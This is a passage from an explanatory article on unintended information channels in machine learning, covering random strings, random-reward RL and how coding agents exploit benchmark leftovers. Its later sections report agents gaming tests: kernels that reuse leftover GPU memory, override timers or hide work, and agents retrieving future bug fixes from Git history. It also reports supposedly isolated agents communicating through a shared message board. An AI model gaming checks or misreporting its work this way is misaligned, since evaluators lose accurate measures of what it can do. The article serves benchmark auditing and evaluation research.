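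The method failed when a model used too little of its string. On a fair coin, QwQ-32B did slightly worse with the string than without it. Of 1,000 strings it wrote for this task, 947 began with the digit 7. In 50 replies it used only the first character, and 45 of those strings began with 7, which led to tails 43 times. This skew towards tails is also good evidence that the string influences the choice. The written calculation alone would not show this, because it could have been a justification added afterwards.

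Arithmetic sets another limit, which the theorems do not cover. On the nine options, DeepSeek R1's distance from the target fell from 44.6 points with strings of eight characters to 14.1 when the model was asked for 24. The distance rose to 26.4 when the model was asked for 128, probably because long sums led to more mistakes. Small models can do worse with the method than without it. For instance, Qwen3-1.7B's flips of a fair coin became much less even.

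Longer reasoning also makes the strings more complex, even at a temperature of zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. But a complex string can still be predictable, because anyone who runs the same model on the same prompt without sampling should get the same string and the same choice.

### Random seeds in place of sampling

Randomness can also enter through the input, as it does in many image generators. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, trained language models with a meaningless random string, called a seed, in front of every example. They then gave the model new seeds and always took the most likely next token, so the seed was the only source of randomness. They call this *seed-conditioning*.

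Their tasks were simple imitations of creative work. In one, the training examples came from a hidden family tree with five parents, each with 500 children. The model had to name two children of the same parent, followed by the parent. The score was the share of its outputs that were correct, different from one another and absent from the training data.

With seeds, the models scored well above zero without any sampling, and longer seeds raised the score. With ordinary sampling and no seeds, a 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma scored close to zero because it kept producing the same few outputs. Seeds made the outputs more varied but did not make the model copy less from its training data.

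Nagarajan and colleagues offer three possible explanations:

- Some of their programs let the sampler choose only among the 50 most likely tokens, and changing the seed changes which tokens those are. This could account for two of the tasks with their smaller model, but not for the others.
- A seed may let the model work out a single idea. Without one, it has to keep many ideas in play at every token and calculate the average of their predictions.
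- A seed may help the model make several connected decisions in advance. In the family tree, the first child already commits the model to a parent, although the parent comes last in the text.

They describe the last two as speculative, and do not know why the method works. A model trained to predict several tokens at once reproduced its training examples when given the old seeds, but produced new and correct outputs when given new ones. This is puzzling because the seeds have no relation to the examples they accompany, so one might expect the model to memorise the pairs and produce nonsense for new seeds. In a generative adversarial network, by contrast, the designer doesn't fix which noise belongs to which image, so the generator can learn a convenient pairing.

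It is also unclear whether seed-conditioning would work on realistic text, and it requires special training. *Sample What You Say* (2026) tried random seeds on a 1.5-billion-parameter model without such training, asking it to follow stated probabilities. With ordinary sampling, the distance from the target was 0.546 with random seeds and 0.542 with a constant seed, so randomizing the seed did not help. Misaki and Akiba had more success when a program gave DeepSeek R1 a new random string for every question, but their prompt told the model to base its choice on the string, and the model could do the arithmetic this required.

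## Training on random rewards: improvement without correct feedback

Some language models get better at mathematics even when their answers are rewarded at random. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found this in *Spurious Rewards* with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small Alibaba model that specialises in mathematics. They trained it by reinforcement learning on a large set of problems, but gave each answer a reward of 1 or 0 with equal probability instead of checking it. The model's accuracy on MATH-500, a benchmark of 500 competition problems, rose by 21.4 percentage points, from 49.4% to 70.8%. Rewarding correct answers raised it by 29.1 points.

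A model that writes a random string can base its choice on that string, but the model in this experiment had no access to the coin tosses. The tosses only determined which answers the next update made more probable, so the training procedure, not the network, used the noise to produce the result.

Two other rewards that should not have helped also raised accuracy. It rose by 13.8 points when the program rewarded any answer in the requested box, right or wrong, and by 24.1 points when it rewarded only answers that matched an incorrect solution. Random rewards given with a probability of 0.001, 0.3 or 0.7 led to similar gains at different speeds. But random rewards did little or nothing for Llama and OLMo2 models, and some of them got worse. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did improve, but only after about 100 training steps.

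### How random rewards change a model

Shao and colleagues used GRPO, which judges each answer relative to the others in its group. Suppose the model gives four answers to a question and the coin tosses produce the rewards (1, 0, 1, 0). Their mean is 0.5 and their standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are

(1, −1, 1, −1)

The update raises the probability of every token in the first and third answers and lowers the probability of the tokens in the other two, regardless of which answers are right.

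The rewards (0, 1, 0, 1) are just as likely and would produce the opposite push. The average push is therefore zero, as Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. Real training deviates from this slightly, for instance because the optimiser rescales each step according to earlier ones. The paper also proves that random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct. Two training runs with the same starting model and the same random draws, but different answer keys, produce the same model because training never uses the key.

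Even when the average push is zero, each update still moves the model. After several hundred updates these movements will not have cancelled exactly, so different runs end in different places. The average over many runs can also shift. Suppose a model uses some method with probability 0.9, which is odds of 9 to 1, and a push is equally likely to triple the odds or divide them by three. The probability becomes 0.964 or 0.75, an average of 0.857, so the method becomes less common on average even though the pushes are equal and opposite. Nothing in this calculation favours correct answers, so the gain needs another explanation.

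In most settings, rewards this noisy teach a model nothing. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, review 58 studies of faulty reward programs. If a program accepts a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones at random, it multiplies the learning signal by

1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

For a coin toss both shares are ½, which leaves no signal. One of the studies trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model, with inverted rewards on 40% of the questions. It still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without errors, but with inverted rewards on half the questions it learned nothing. (Errors that a model can learn to trigger, such as loopholes in a test harness, can do far more damage than random ones.)

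### Clipping and existing habits

GRPO often updates the model several times on the same answers. To keep the model from changing too much, a rule called *clipping* compares each token's current probability with its probability when the model wrote the answer. With the usual setting of ε = 0.2, a positive advantage stops pushing a token's probability up once it reaches 1.2 times its original value, and a negative advantage stops pushing it down once it falls to 0.8 times that value.

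For a token with a probability of 0.85, clipping sets an upper limit of 1.2 × 0.85 = 1.02, which no probability can reach, and a lower limit of 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.68. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the limits are 0.024 and 0.016. Clipping can therefore restrain pushes in both directions on the unlikely token, but only downward pushes on the likely one. Random rewards push up and down equally often, so these unequal limits could cause the model to drift towards whatever it already does most. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* relates this to a known complaint that clipping makes it hard for a model to explore unlikely options.

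In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the improvement to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's habit of writing Python code as part of its reasoning. Before training, the model did this in 65% of its answers, although it could not run the code. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to over 90%. Prompting the model to write code, or rewarding it for doing so, also improved its accuracy.

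More code cannot account for the whole gain, however. The figures from before training fit together exactly:

0.65 × 60.9% + 0.35 × 28.0% = 49.4%

If the share of answers with code rises to 90% and the success rates with and without code stay the same, overall accuracy is 57.6%. Even if every answer contained code, it would be 60.9%, about ten points below what the model reached, so its answers with code must also have become more accurate.

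If the clipping explanation is right, random rewards bring out an ability the model already has, which is called *elicitation*, and teach it nothing new. That would also explain why other model families did not benefit, since strengthening a habit helps only if the habit is a good one. Shao and colleagues warn that such gains are not real improvements in capability.

In 2025, Oertell, Zhan and colleagues trained models on random rewards and found no consistent gain. Accuracy could rise or fall considerably with GRPO and with PPO, an older algorithm that uses the same clipping rule. With simpler algorithms, accuracy stayed flat under random rewards and rose only when the rewards were correct. They also tested GRPO and a basic algorithm, REINFORCE, on a simple choice between several options, without a language model. GRPO favoured the options that had been likely at the start, but REINFORCE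 did not. These results support the idea that GRPO with random rewards strengthens existing tendencies, but not that it reliably improves reasoning.

The most direct test of clipping's role is to switch it off. Chen, Li and colleagues (*Exploration vs Exploitation*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards in repeated runs with and without clipping. Accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. In the runs with clipping, it affected at most 0.2% of tokens. Clipping made the model's answers less varied, and training without it made them more varied, but accuracy could rise in either case.

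Chen and colleagues also calculate that the random pushes are at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes to them, and conclude that clipping is too weak to improve the model. This argument is less convincing than their experiment, because random pushes largely cancel. Their sum grows only with the square root of the number of answers, while the total from a steady bias grows in proportion to that number. A bias one seventeenth as large as the pushes would match their sum after about 17² ≈ 290 answers, far fewer than a training run uses.

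Better evidence comes from an early set of 55 runs by Mao and colleagues. In these runs, no token's probability ever left the range that clipping allows, yet one run with random rewards improved from 16.0% to 85.5%. Clipping is therefore not necessary for the gains, though it may contribute to them in some set-ups.

### Memorised problems and low starting scores

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected *contamination*, meaning that Qwen2.5's training data had included the benchmark's problems. They gave several models only the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and let them continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest of the problem word for word in 54.6% of cases, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. It also correctly answered 53.6% of these incomplete problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama.

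In one example, the prompt broke off after "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". The related model Qwen2.5-7B added the missing condition, that 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. Nobody could deduce that condition from the opening words. On a version of the benchmark from May 2025, after the models' release, Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed none of the problems exactly and answered 2% correctly.

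Wu and colleagues tested whether contamination also explained the effect of random rewards by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic expressions. Correct rewards steadily improved the model beyond what the original could achieve with 16 attempts at each problem. Random rewards made training unstable and gave no reliable gain. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model's arithmetic. On this account, random rewards elicit memorised answers rather than mathematical skill, whereas correct rewards can teach the model something new.

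Shao and colleagues' results on the AIME, a yearly mathematics competition, fit this explanation. On the 2024 problems, random rewards raised accuracy by 10.2 points, and rewards based on correct answers raised it by 15.3. On the 2025 problems, which are newer than the models' training data, the rewards that did not use correct answers changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points. But each year has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

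Some of the gain may also come from a starting score that was too low. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B did much worse on MATH-500 with its official chat template, the standard text placed around each question, than without it. Much of the improvement from training only restored the score the model could already reach without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu raised a similar objection to several papers on reinforcement learning, including the one by Shao and colleagues. Graphcore Research's *Spurious Rewards* roughly estimates that a fair starting score would reduce the gain to about 5 points for random rewards and about 15 for correct ones.

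Starting scores can differ a great deal. For Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500, Shao and colleagues measured 41.6% before training, but a study in Gupta and Joshi's review started from 4.8%. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a follow-up by Shao's team, a prompt unrelated to mathematics raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by 19.4 points over the default prompt without any training, nearly as much as random rewards did. Changing the prompt cannot teach a model mathematics, so the model must already have had at least enough ability to account for that gain.

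### Model strength

Chen and colleagues doubt that contamination is the main cause, because random rewards also helped a version of Llama that had been *distilled*, or trained on the output of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, then collapsed as training became unstable. It also improved with clipping. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also be contaminated, did not make similar gains. This evidence is not decisive, because the distilled Llama's base model and teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500, as Chen and colleagues note.

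Their own explanation is that strong models have less to lose from wrong rewards. Suppose 12 of a model's 16 answers to a question are right. With correct rewards, the average is 0.75, so each right answer is 0.25 above average, and together the right answers have a surplus of 3. Random rewards reduce this surplus by giving 1 to some wrong answers and 0 to some right ones. If n of G answers are right, the expected loss is

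n × (G − n) / G

Once more than half the answers are right, this loss shrinks as n grows, and less of it comes from rewarding wrong answers. Chen and colleagues conclude that a strong model is more likely to improve and that its accuracy should fluctuate less.

Difficulty also matters, because a model that is strong on easy problems can be weak on hard ones. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems, which are harder than those in the original experiment, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much. The distilled Llama and the larger QwQ-32B improved steadily at first on the same problems.

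The formula explains the fluctuations better than the gains. With 12 right answers out of 16, the expected loss is 12 × 4 / 16 = 3, which is the entire surplus from correct rewards. The loss and the surplus are equal for any number of right answers, because both are n × (G − n) / G. On average, then, random rewards give right answers no advantage over wrong ones, however strong the model is. A model with only 4 right answers out of 16 has the same expected loss as one with 12.

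If the model's initial strength is what matters, the gains again come from eliciting ability it already had, since it must give many right answers before training starts. *Mirage or Method?* similarly finds that surprising results such as this one depend on how well the model can already do the task, as measured by whether any of several attempts succeeds.

### Two models trained on the same answers

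Mao and colleagues designed an experiment to separate a model's own properties from the quality of the answers it produces. They used two versions of OLMo-2 7B, whose developers published copies from many stages of training. The earlier version came from the end of general training on mostly web text. The later one was trained on another 5 billion tokens of selected material, including school-level mathematics problems.

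Each version wrote four answers to each of 500 arithmetic word problems. The researchers then trained both versions on both sets of answers, so both learned from the same text with the same random rewards. They did this 16 times without clipping, with new answers and coin tosses each time. A program had generated the problems from templates, and 200 of them were used only for testing. The table shows percentage accuracy on those 200.

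| Answers written by | Version trained | Start | Median at end | Mean at end | Best at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.1 | 9.5 |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5 | 11.5 | 18.0 | 80.0 |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5 | 4.5 | 5.4 | 14.0 |
| Later | Later | 13.5 | 19.0 | 27.2 | 57.0 |

The rise from 13.5% to 80.0% came from the best of 16 runs. The mean gain across all 16 was only 4.5 points, and the median run ended two points below its starting score. Three runs gained more than ten points, while six ended at 5% or lower.

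The later version nevertheless gained more on average from either set of answers. Chance had rewarded the same wrong answers for both versions, so the number of misplaced rewards cannot explain the difference. Mao and colleagues attribute it to *reachability*, which they define as the highest expected score that a model can reach from its current state with a given amount of training and a given set of permitted methods:

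Reach = max over permitted methods of E[score after training]

Here E is the average over the random draws in training. Random rewards give a lower bound on reachability for methods that never use the correct answers, since another such method might work better.

The statistical evidence for the difference is weak. Of the six comparisons Mao and colleagues planned, only one was significant after correction for multiple tests. It showed that the later version's accuracy changed more, in either direction, when both versions learned from the earlier version's answers.

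The result also depends on how the answers are scored. Both versions sometimes finished a problem and then invented another, and the scoring program could take a number from the invented one. When the researchers ignored everything after the start of a new question, the earlier version began at 41.5% and the later one at 14.5%, so the supposedly weaker version was ahead. Training then lowered the earlier version's mean score to 28.8% or 21.2%, depending on the source of the answers, and raised the later version's to 38.4% or 39.3%. The two versions still responded differently to training, but their low starting scores under the original scoring had partly reflected how they ended their answers rather than how well they could calculate.

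### When random rewards start to work

In a larger experiment, Mao and colleagues trained 37 versions of OLMo-2 from different stages of its development on their own answers. The earliest versions hardly improved even with correct rewards. At the end of general training, the model gained an average of 79.5 points in accuracy from correct rewards and 4.3 from random ones. Soon after training on the selected material began, random rewards raised accuracy by an average of 26.8 points, mainly because four of eight runs ended with accuracy between 59% and 77.5%.

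That peak did not last. Over the 12 versions from this later phase, the average gain from random rewards varied between −11.8 and +26.8 points without a clear trend, and the average over all 96 runs was 3.7 points. With correct rewards, nearly all of these versions reached almost 100%.

The test problems were new, so the model could not have recalled their answers, and contamination in that sense cannot explain the successful runs. The selected material had, however, made the model familiar with this type of problem. The average gain was 3.7 points, with wide variation between runs, which is not far from Wu and colleagues' finding of no reliable gain on new arithmetic.

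Mao and colleagues also tested which part of the training prompt matters by replacing the arithmetic problems with other text. They used the last of the 12 versions, which started at about 20.5%. In all but the last row of the table, they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Scores are in per cent.

| Content of the training prompts | Runs | Best | Mean | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or lower |
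|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic problems | 32 | 78.0 | 14.0 | 3 | 15 |
| The same problems with shuffled words | 16 | 55.5 | 15.6 | 2 | 6 |
| Questions on unrelated subjects | 16 | 86.5 | 23.3 | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the instruction | 32 | 68.5 | 17.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 23.0 | 20.4 | 0 | 0 |

Real problems were not necessary for large gains and did not give the best average. Large changes seem to have depended on the instruction. Half of the runs on random tokens changed by more than ten points, up or down, when the instruction was included, and none did without it. Presumably the instruction made the model write something like a solution even when there was no problem to solve, so random updates affected how it did mathematics. The comparison is imperfect because the two sets of random tokens also differed slightly in other ways.

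Qwen2.5-7B responded similarly. With the instruction, its eight runs on random tokens ended between 0% and 91.5%, with an average gain of 6.6 points. Without it, they stayed between 43% and 51%. Mao and colleagues also cite a study by Clay and colleagues (2026) in which Qwen2.5-Math improved under random rewards with mathematics prompts. When the prompts came from general conversations, it barely improved on one benchmark and did not improve on another.

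If a model reaches an ability through training on random rewards, that does not show whether it had the whole ability beforehand. Random rewards cannot teach a model which answers are right, but it could still learn something from the prompts or its own answers, or only change how it presents its answers. In the larger experiment, 15 of the 96 runs from the later phase ended with a score of at least 50%. The models had become better at producing the right number, but not at following the formatting instruction. When the researchers counted only answers on a separate line in the requested format, 11 of the 15 runs scored zero.

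### Picking the best run

Using the correct answers to pick the best of many models trained on random rewards reintroduces information about correctness. Mao and colleagues prove that choosing one of N finished models adds at most log₂ N bits of this information. For 16 runs the limit is 4 bits, which seems negligible compared with an answer key for 200 problems.

Four bits can still make a large difference, because a single bit is enough to choose between an excellent model and a useless one. When the later version of OLMo-2 learned from the earlier version's answers, the average run ended at 18.0% and the best at 80.0%, a difference of 62 points. Luck on the test alone does not explain the high score, since the standard error of a score of 80% on 200 problems is under three points. But identifying the best of the 16 models required an answer key.

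Bird and Layzell's genetic algorithm found its oscillators in a similar way, but here random rewards produce the variants and the answer key selects among them. Reachability is defined by the expected score, which avoids this selection problem, but many of Mao and colleagues' graphs show the best run at each stage.

Choosing when to stop training has the same effect. Of the 96 runs from the later phase, 35 reached 50% at one of the scheduled tests, but only 15 were still at that level at the end. Picking the best of five tests in each of 16 runs means choosing among 80 models, which can add as much as 6.3 bits of information about correctness. The training settings can carry such information too. Mao and colleagues chose their learning rate after an exploratory search of 1,224 runs, so even their averages come from a procedure they chose partly by its results.

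## Coding agents and leftovers in the test environment

A coding agent is a language model that can read files, run commands and edit code over many steps. Some programs that check these agents' answers have left the right answer where the agent or its code could read it. In one case, the answer was still in a graphics processor's memory. In another, it was in the version history of the software that the agent had to repair.

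### How a kernel test works

A graphics processor (GPU) performs thousands of calculations at once. A *kernel* is a program that carries out one operation on a GPU, such as multiplying two large tables of numbers. Neural networks run mostly on kernels, so faster kernels save money, but few people have the expertise to write them. Many groups have therefore tried to get language models to write kernels.

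KernelBench, a popular set of such tasks, gives the model a correct but not especially fast version of an operation, called the *reference*, written in PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks. The model has to write a faster kernel with the same output. A program called the *test harness* generates random inputs, runs the reference and the candidate kernel on them, and compares their outputs, allowing for small rounding differences. If the outputs match, it times the candidate.

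In *Kevin* (2025), Baronio, Marsella and colleagues used these tasks to train a language model by reinforcement learning. An incorrect kernel scored 0, and a correct one scored

0.3 + T_baseline / T_kernel

where the two times are those of PyTorch and the candidate. A kernel can therefore earn an undeserved score by passing the comparison without doing the whole calculation, or by making the measured time shorter than the real one.

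### The right answer left in memory

Reserving GPU memory is slow, so PyTorch reuses blocks that a program has finished with, without erasing them first. KernelBench's harness ran the reference immediately before the candidate, so the candidate's output could end up in memory that had just held the reference's output.

Suppose the right answer is 3, 8, 5, 2. The harness saves a copy for the comparison and frees the original memory block. The candidate then allocates memory for four numbers and gets the same block, which still contains 3, 8, 5, 2. If the candidate calculates only the first two numbers, its output is still 3, 8, 5, 2, and it passes. If doing half the work lets it finish in half PyTorch's time, it scores 2.3, while a complete kernel that matches PyTorch's time scores 1.3.

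This can happen by accident. A kernel with an ordinary bug that leaves part of its output unwritten would fail in normal use but pass this test, and it would run faster than a correct kernel.

An early public case was the AI CUDA Engineer, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. (CUDA is NVIDIA's system for programming its GPUs.) Language models wrote the kernels, and an evolutionary search kept the best ones to improve further. Sakana reported that some ran 10 to 100 times as fast as PyTorch's own operations. Outside users soon found that a kernel with one of the largest reported gains was slower than PyTorch. Sakana then acknowledged that its system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. The company tightened the harness and said it would revise its paper. The exploit was probably the one described above,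 since Sakana's system also worked on KernelBench tasks.

Baronio and colleagues found the fault while preparing their training tasks. They fixed it by running the candidate before the reference, so that the reference had not yet produced an answer to leave behind. They did not report how many kernels had benefited from the fault, so it is hard to say how much it distorted earlier results.

Leftover data can also distort timing. A GPU has a small, fast memory called a cache, which holds recently used data. When a harness runs the same kernel many times in a row, the inputs may still be in the cache, so even a legitimate kernel can look faster than it would be in practice. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), a set of 235 kernel tasks from NVIDIA, therefore clears the cache before every timed run. It also prepares the reference outputs separately, gives each run fresh copies of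 its inputs at new memory addresses, and checks the candidate kernel on several random inputs.

### What NVIDIA's harness rejected

Lin and colleagues tested their tasks with a group of agents that wrote and improved kernels. The harness, together with a language model that inspected the code, rejected 589 submissions, or 14.5% of the total.

| What the submission did | Number | Share of all submissions, % |
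|---|---|---|
| Calculated at lower precision than the task required | 259 | 6.4 |
| Overrode functions used for timing | 134 | 3.3 |
| Put work where the timer did not measure it | 100 | 2.5 |
| Stored a correct output and returned it during timing | 67 | 1.6 |
| Other types | 29 | 0.7 |

None of these types is a true leftover like the reference answer in memory. The stored output is the closest, since it also replaces the calculation with information from an earlier run. The difference is that the submission's own code saved that answer. Overriding the timer is plainly interference, because such code has no use outside a test. Timer overrides and hidden work together account for 234 of the 589 rejections.

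Lower precision, the largest group, is less clear-cut. Calculating with fewer digits is a common way to speed up a neural network, and Lin and colleagues allow it when the input and output formats match and the result stays within a tight tolerance.

Code alone does not always show whether an exploit was deliberate. One submission used a feature that records a sequence of GPU operations and replays it, but a mismatch between two software libraries left the recording empty. The first pass had put the right answer into the output memory, where it remained while the timed replays did nothing. Lin and colleagues describe this as a particularly sophisticated way of hiding work, but a programmer could do the same thing by accident.

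The counts include only what the checks caught. As a further check, Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest time in which the hardware could possibly finish each task:

T_min = max(operations / operations per second, bytes moved / bytes per second)

The limit for one of their examples is 0.06 milliseconds. A kernel with a shorter measured time goes to review, because either it skipped some of the work or the limit is wrong. This check would miss a kernel that cheats but has a measured time above the limit.

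### Future bug fixes in the repository

SWE-bench, one of the best-known tests of coding agents, uses real bugs from open-source software. The agent receives a bug report and the project's *repository* (its files and their recorded history) as it was before the developers fixed the bug. Hidden tests then check whether the agent's fix works.

Most projects keep their history in Git, a program that stores a snapshot of the files for each recorded change, or *commit*. Going back to an old commit changes the visible files but doesn't delete the later snapshots. Someone who builds a test by copying a project and restoring its 2019 version may therefore leave every later fix in the same folder. An agent can find one of these fixes while looking through the history, which is normal for a programmer.

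In 2025, users of SWE-bench Verified, a checked selection of 500 problems, noticed that some agents had found their fixes in the project's later history. The benchmark's code for removing that history had missed some of it. The maintainers released corrected versions and said the fault had affected only a tiny fraction of runs, all with recent models. However, they had made only a quick search and had no automatic way to check old runs.

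According to *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), the developers of IQuest-Coder-V1 reported a score of 81.4%, but the model had copied roughly a quarter of its correct answers from the history.

Related benchmarks also left future commits in their test environments. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that these commits had been removed from SWE-bench-Multilingual only for Python projects. In the other projects, agents could use the reference number in a task description to find the fix. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) found future commits in the public version of SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with 731 problems. Both studies removed the commits and tested the same models again.

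| Benchmark | Model | Change in score, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench-Multilingual | Opus 4.7 | −8.0 |
| SWE-bench-Multilingual | Kimi 2.6 | −5.0 |
| SWE-bench-Multilingual | Qwen 3.6-flash | −2.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Opus 4.6 | −6.9 |
| SWE-bench Pro | Sonnet 4.6 | −3.7 |
| SWE-bench Pro | GPT-5.4 | −3.3 |

The smaller changes could be partly due to chance, but none of the eight models in the Multilingual comparison scored higher after the clean-up. The effect also depends on how often a model looks at the history. When prompted to look at it, Qwen3.6 27B scored about 17 points higher on the leaky version of SWE-bench Pro than on the clean one.

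### Copied fixes and inflated scores

Copying can inflate a score by much less than the number of copied fixes, because a model may copy a fix it could have written itself. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, examined 731 runs by Opus 4.8 Max. The model found the fix on the public web in 57% of them and in the repository's history in 9%. *Arctic-SWE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives further figures from Cursor's study. The model solved 87.1% of SWE-bench Pro, and 63% of those solutions were retrieved fixes, so it had retrieved the answer to about 55% of all the problems. After Cursor closed both routes, the model still solved 73.0%. At most 45 of those 73 points came from the other problems, so at least 28 came from problems whose fixes it had previously retrieved. The model could therefore solve at least about half of those problems by itself.

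A smaller test by Liu and colleagues fits this. A model with 27 billion parameters solved 30 of 60 trials in a sealed environment and 39 of 60 when the history and the network were open. Of those 39 successes, 19 used the history or the network, although the total rose by only nine.

To repair the repositories, Liu and colleagues remove every label and link that leads to later commits, then delete the snapshots that nothing points to. A clean-up step can fail without stopping the run, so they check afterwards that no labels or links remain. With this check, they found that one of their training runs had gone on for 240 steps without the clean-up. They report that SWE-bench Verified is now clean, while SWE-bench Pro still contains the fixes.

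A later version of the code can also remain outside the repository. Cursor describes an agent that was given a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing program. The agent tried to reproduce the bug with the copy of jq installed on the test system. That copy was newer than the fix, which gave the agent a clue that a solution already existed.

### Audits of whole benchmarks

Wang and colleagues built a tool, BenchJack, that uses a coding agent to look for such faults before anyone runs the benchmark. They sorted past incidents into eight classes of flaw. One class is shipping the answers with the test, as happened with the repository histories. Another is letting the agent's work share an environment with the program that grades it, as in the case of the leftover GPU memory.

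BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks and produced near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any task. On SWE-bench, for instance, the grading program restored the official test files but kept other files the agent had added, and such a file could change every reported test result to a pass.

These scores show what is possible when an agent has instructions to look for exploits, and not how often models use them in ordinary tests. (Wang and colleagues also use the tool to repair benchmarks automatically.)

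NIST, the US standards institute, used records of its own evaluations to estimate how often agents cheat. Language models reviewed the records and scored how likely it was that the agent had cheated. On SWE-bench Verified, at least 0.1% of runs succeeded because the agent had looked up or installed a newer version of the code. On Cybench, a set of computer-security puzzles, at least 0.3% succeeded because the agent had found answers online. These figures are from 2025, before the models in Cursor's study existed.

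NIST calls this kind of cheating *solution contamination* and distinguishes it from *grader gaming*, in which an agent exploits a gap in the scoring. NIST defines cheating by what the evaluator intended, not by whether the model broke a stated rule or should have known better. This definition suits leftovers well, because a kernel that passes because of old data in memory makes the measurement wrong whether or not anyone meant it to.

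Agents can also leave information for one another. In its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), the independent evaluator METR found that supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated through a shared message board during an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Learned in training or worked out during a task

An agent may use a leftover because training has rewarded it for doing so, or because it finds an opportunity while working on a task. Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence for the effect of training. They trained a model with 9 billion parameters on repositories that still contained the future fixes. The model looked past the current commit in about 5% of its rollouts at step 10 and in 99% by step 200. Looking ahead raised the average reward by 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, so reinforcement learning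 made it more common.

Difficult tasks can strengthen this effect. Baronio and colleagues first trained a smaller model that rarely managed to write a correct kernel. It often copied the reference instead, which counted as correct and ran exactly as fast as PyTorch. Under GRPO, if k of the n attempts in a group earn the same reward and the rest earn nothing, each successful attempt has an advantage of

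√((n − k) / k)

When a copied reference is the only success among 16 attempts, the number Baronio and colleagues used in training, its advantage is √15 ≈ 3.9. If eight attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of only 1. Training therefore reinforces a trick especially strongly when it works and everything else fails. Baronio and colleagues switched to a stronger model, which sped up the simple parts of some tasks and left the hard part to PyTorch. The researchers then gave no reward to answers that called PyTorch's own operations.

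Removing the leftover is enough to correct a benchmark score, but Liu and colleagues point out that a model must be retrained if it has learned to retrieve answers.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) tested whether models look for answers even when there are none to find. The 20 tasks came from three large software projects, including the Linux operating system. Gui removed all later commits, blocked the network and made the files read-only. Eight of the nine models still searched for the fix on some tasks. They usually began with an honest attempt, then turned to the repository's history when they got stuck, and some went on to search the rest of the file system. None did so on two of the simplest tasks, one of which was correcting an email address. The ninth model, Claude Opus 4.8, only inspected installed software once, on a task where that was reasonable.

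Gui concludes that the models learned this shortcut from training environments that leaked the answer. That is plausible, given what happened in Liu and colleagues' training run. All the models also had the same tools and instructions, so the differences must come from the models. But Gui had no access to their training, and in some of the records the models also reasoned about the task. In one, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash recognised the set-up as a benchmark, reasoned that such tests often copy a whole project and roll it back to an earlier version, and looked for the missing commits. In another, GLM 5.3 Flash recalled that the developers had fixed the bug and tried to download their version. When that failed, it worked out a fix from the code. Training may have taught these models to look for an existing answer, and they may have worked out where to look from the task.

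Exploits can also spread without training when a search reuses successful attempts as starting points for later ones. In Lin and colleagues' system, each new round of agents could start from kernels that had passed in earlier rounds, and Sakana's evolutionary search worked similarly. If a kernel leaves its output unwritten but passes because of data left in memory, its short running time makes it a likely starting point for the next round, even if no model has worked out why it passed.

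## How to establish which channel a result came from

A kernel that leaves half its output unwritten can pass the same test as one that does the whole calculation, so a score alone doesn't show where a result came from. Researchers have to change the suspected channel and see whether the result changes. The table compares the main cases by what the unintended channel supplied, what exploited it and what happened without it.

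| Case | What the channel supplied | What exploited it | Result without the channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved oscillator and soldering iron | Probably small disturbances in the power supply | Wiring found by an evolutionary search | Stopped, but worked again once set up afresh |
| CycleGAN's hidden signal | A message describing the photograph | Trained weights | Reconstruction failed |
| Zero padding | A clue to position | Trained weights | Position was harder to read, but not gone |
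| Colour fringes | A clue to position | Trained weights | Position estimates got worse |
| Batch statistics | A clue to which images match | Trained weights | Rapid overfitting stopped |
| Trace of the image in diffusion noise | A clue to brightness | Trained weights | Medium brightness, until retraining without the trace |
| Filler tokens in DeepSeek V3 | Room for computation | Trained weights | 31% of equations solved instead of 61% |
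| Random strings | Randomness | The model's written reasoning | Nearly always the same choice |
| Random rewards | Random variation | The update rule | Gains stayed in the weights, but were unreliable on new problems |
| Leftover GPU memory | The correct output | Kernels favoured by a search or a reward | An incomplete kernel fails |
| Future bug fixes | A finished solution | An agent's reasoning, sometimes strengthened by training | Scores fell, mostly by 2–8 points but by 14–17 in some tests |

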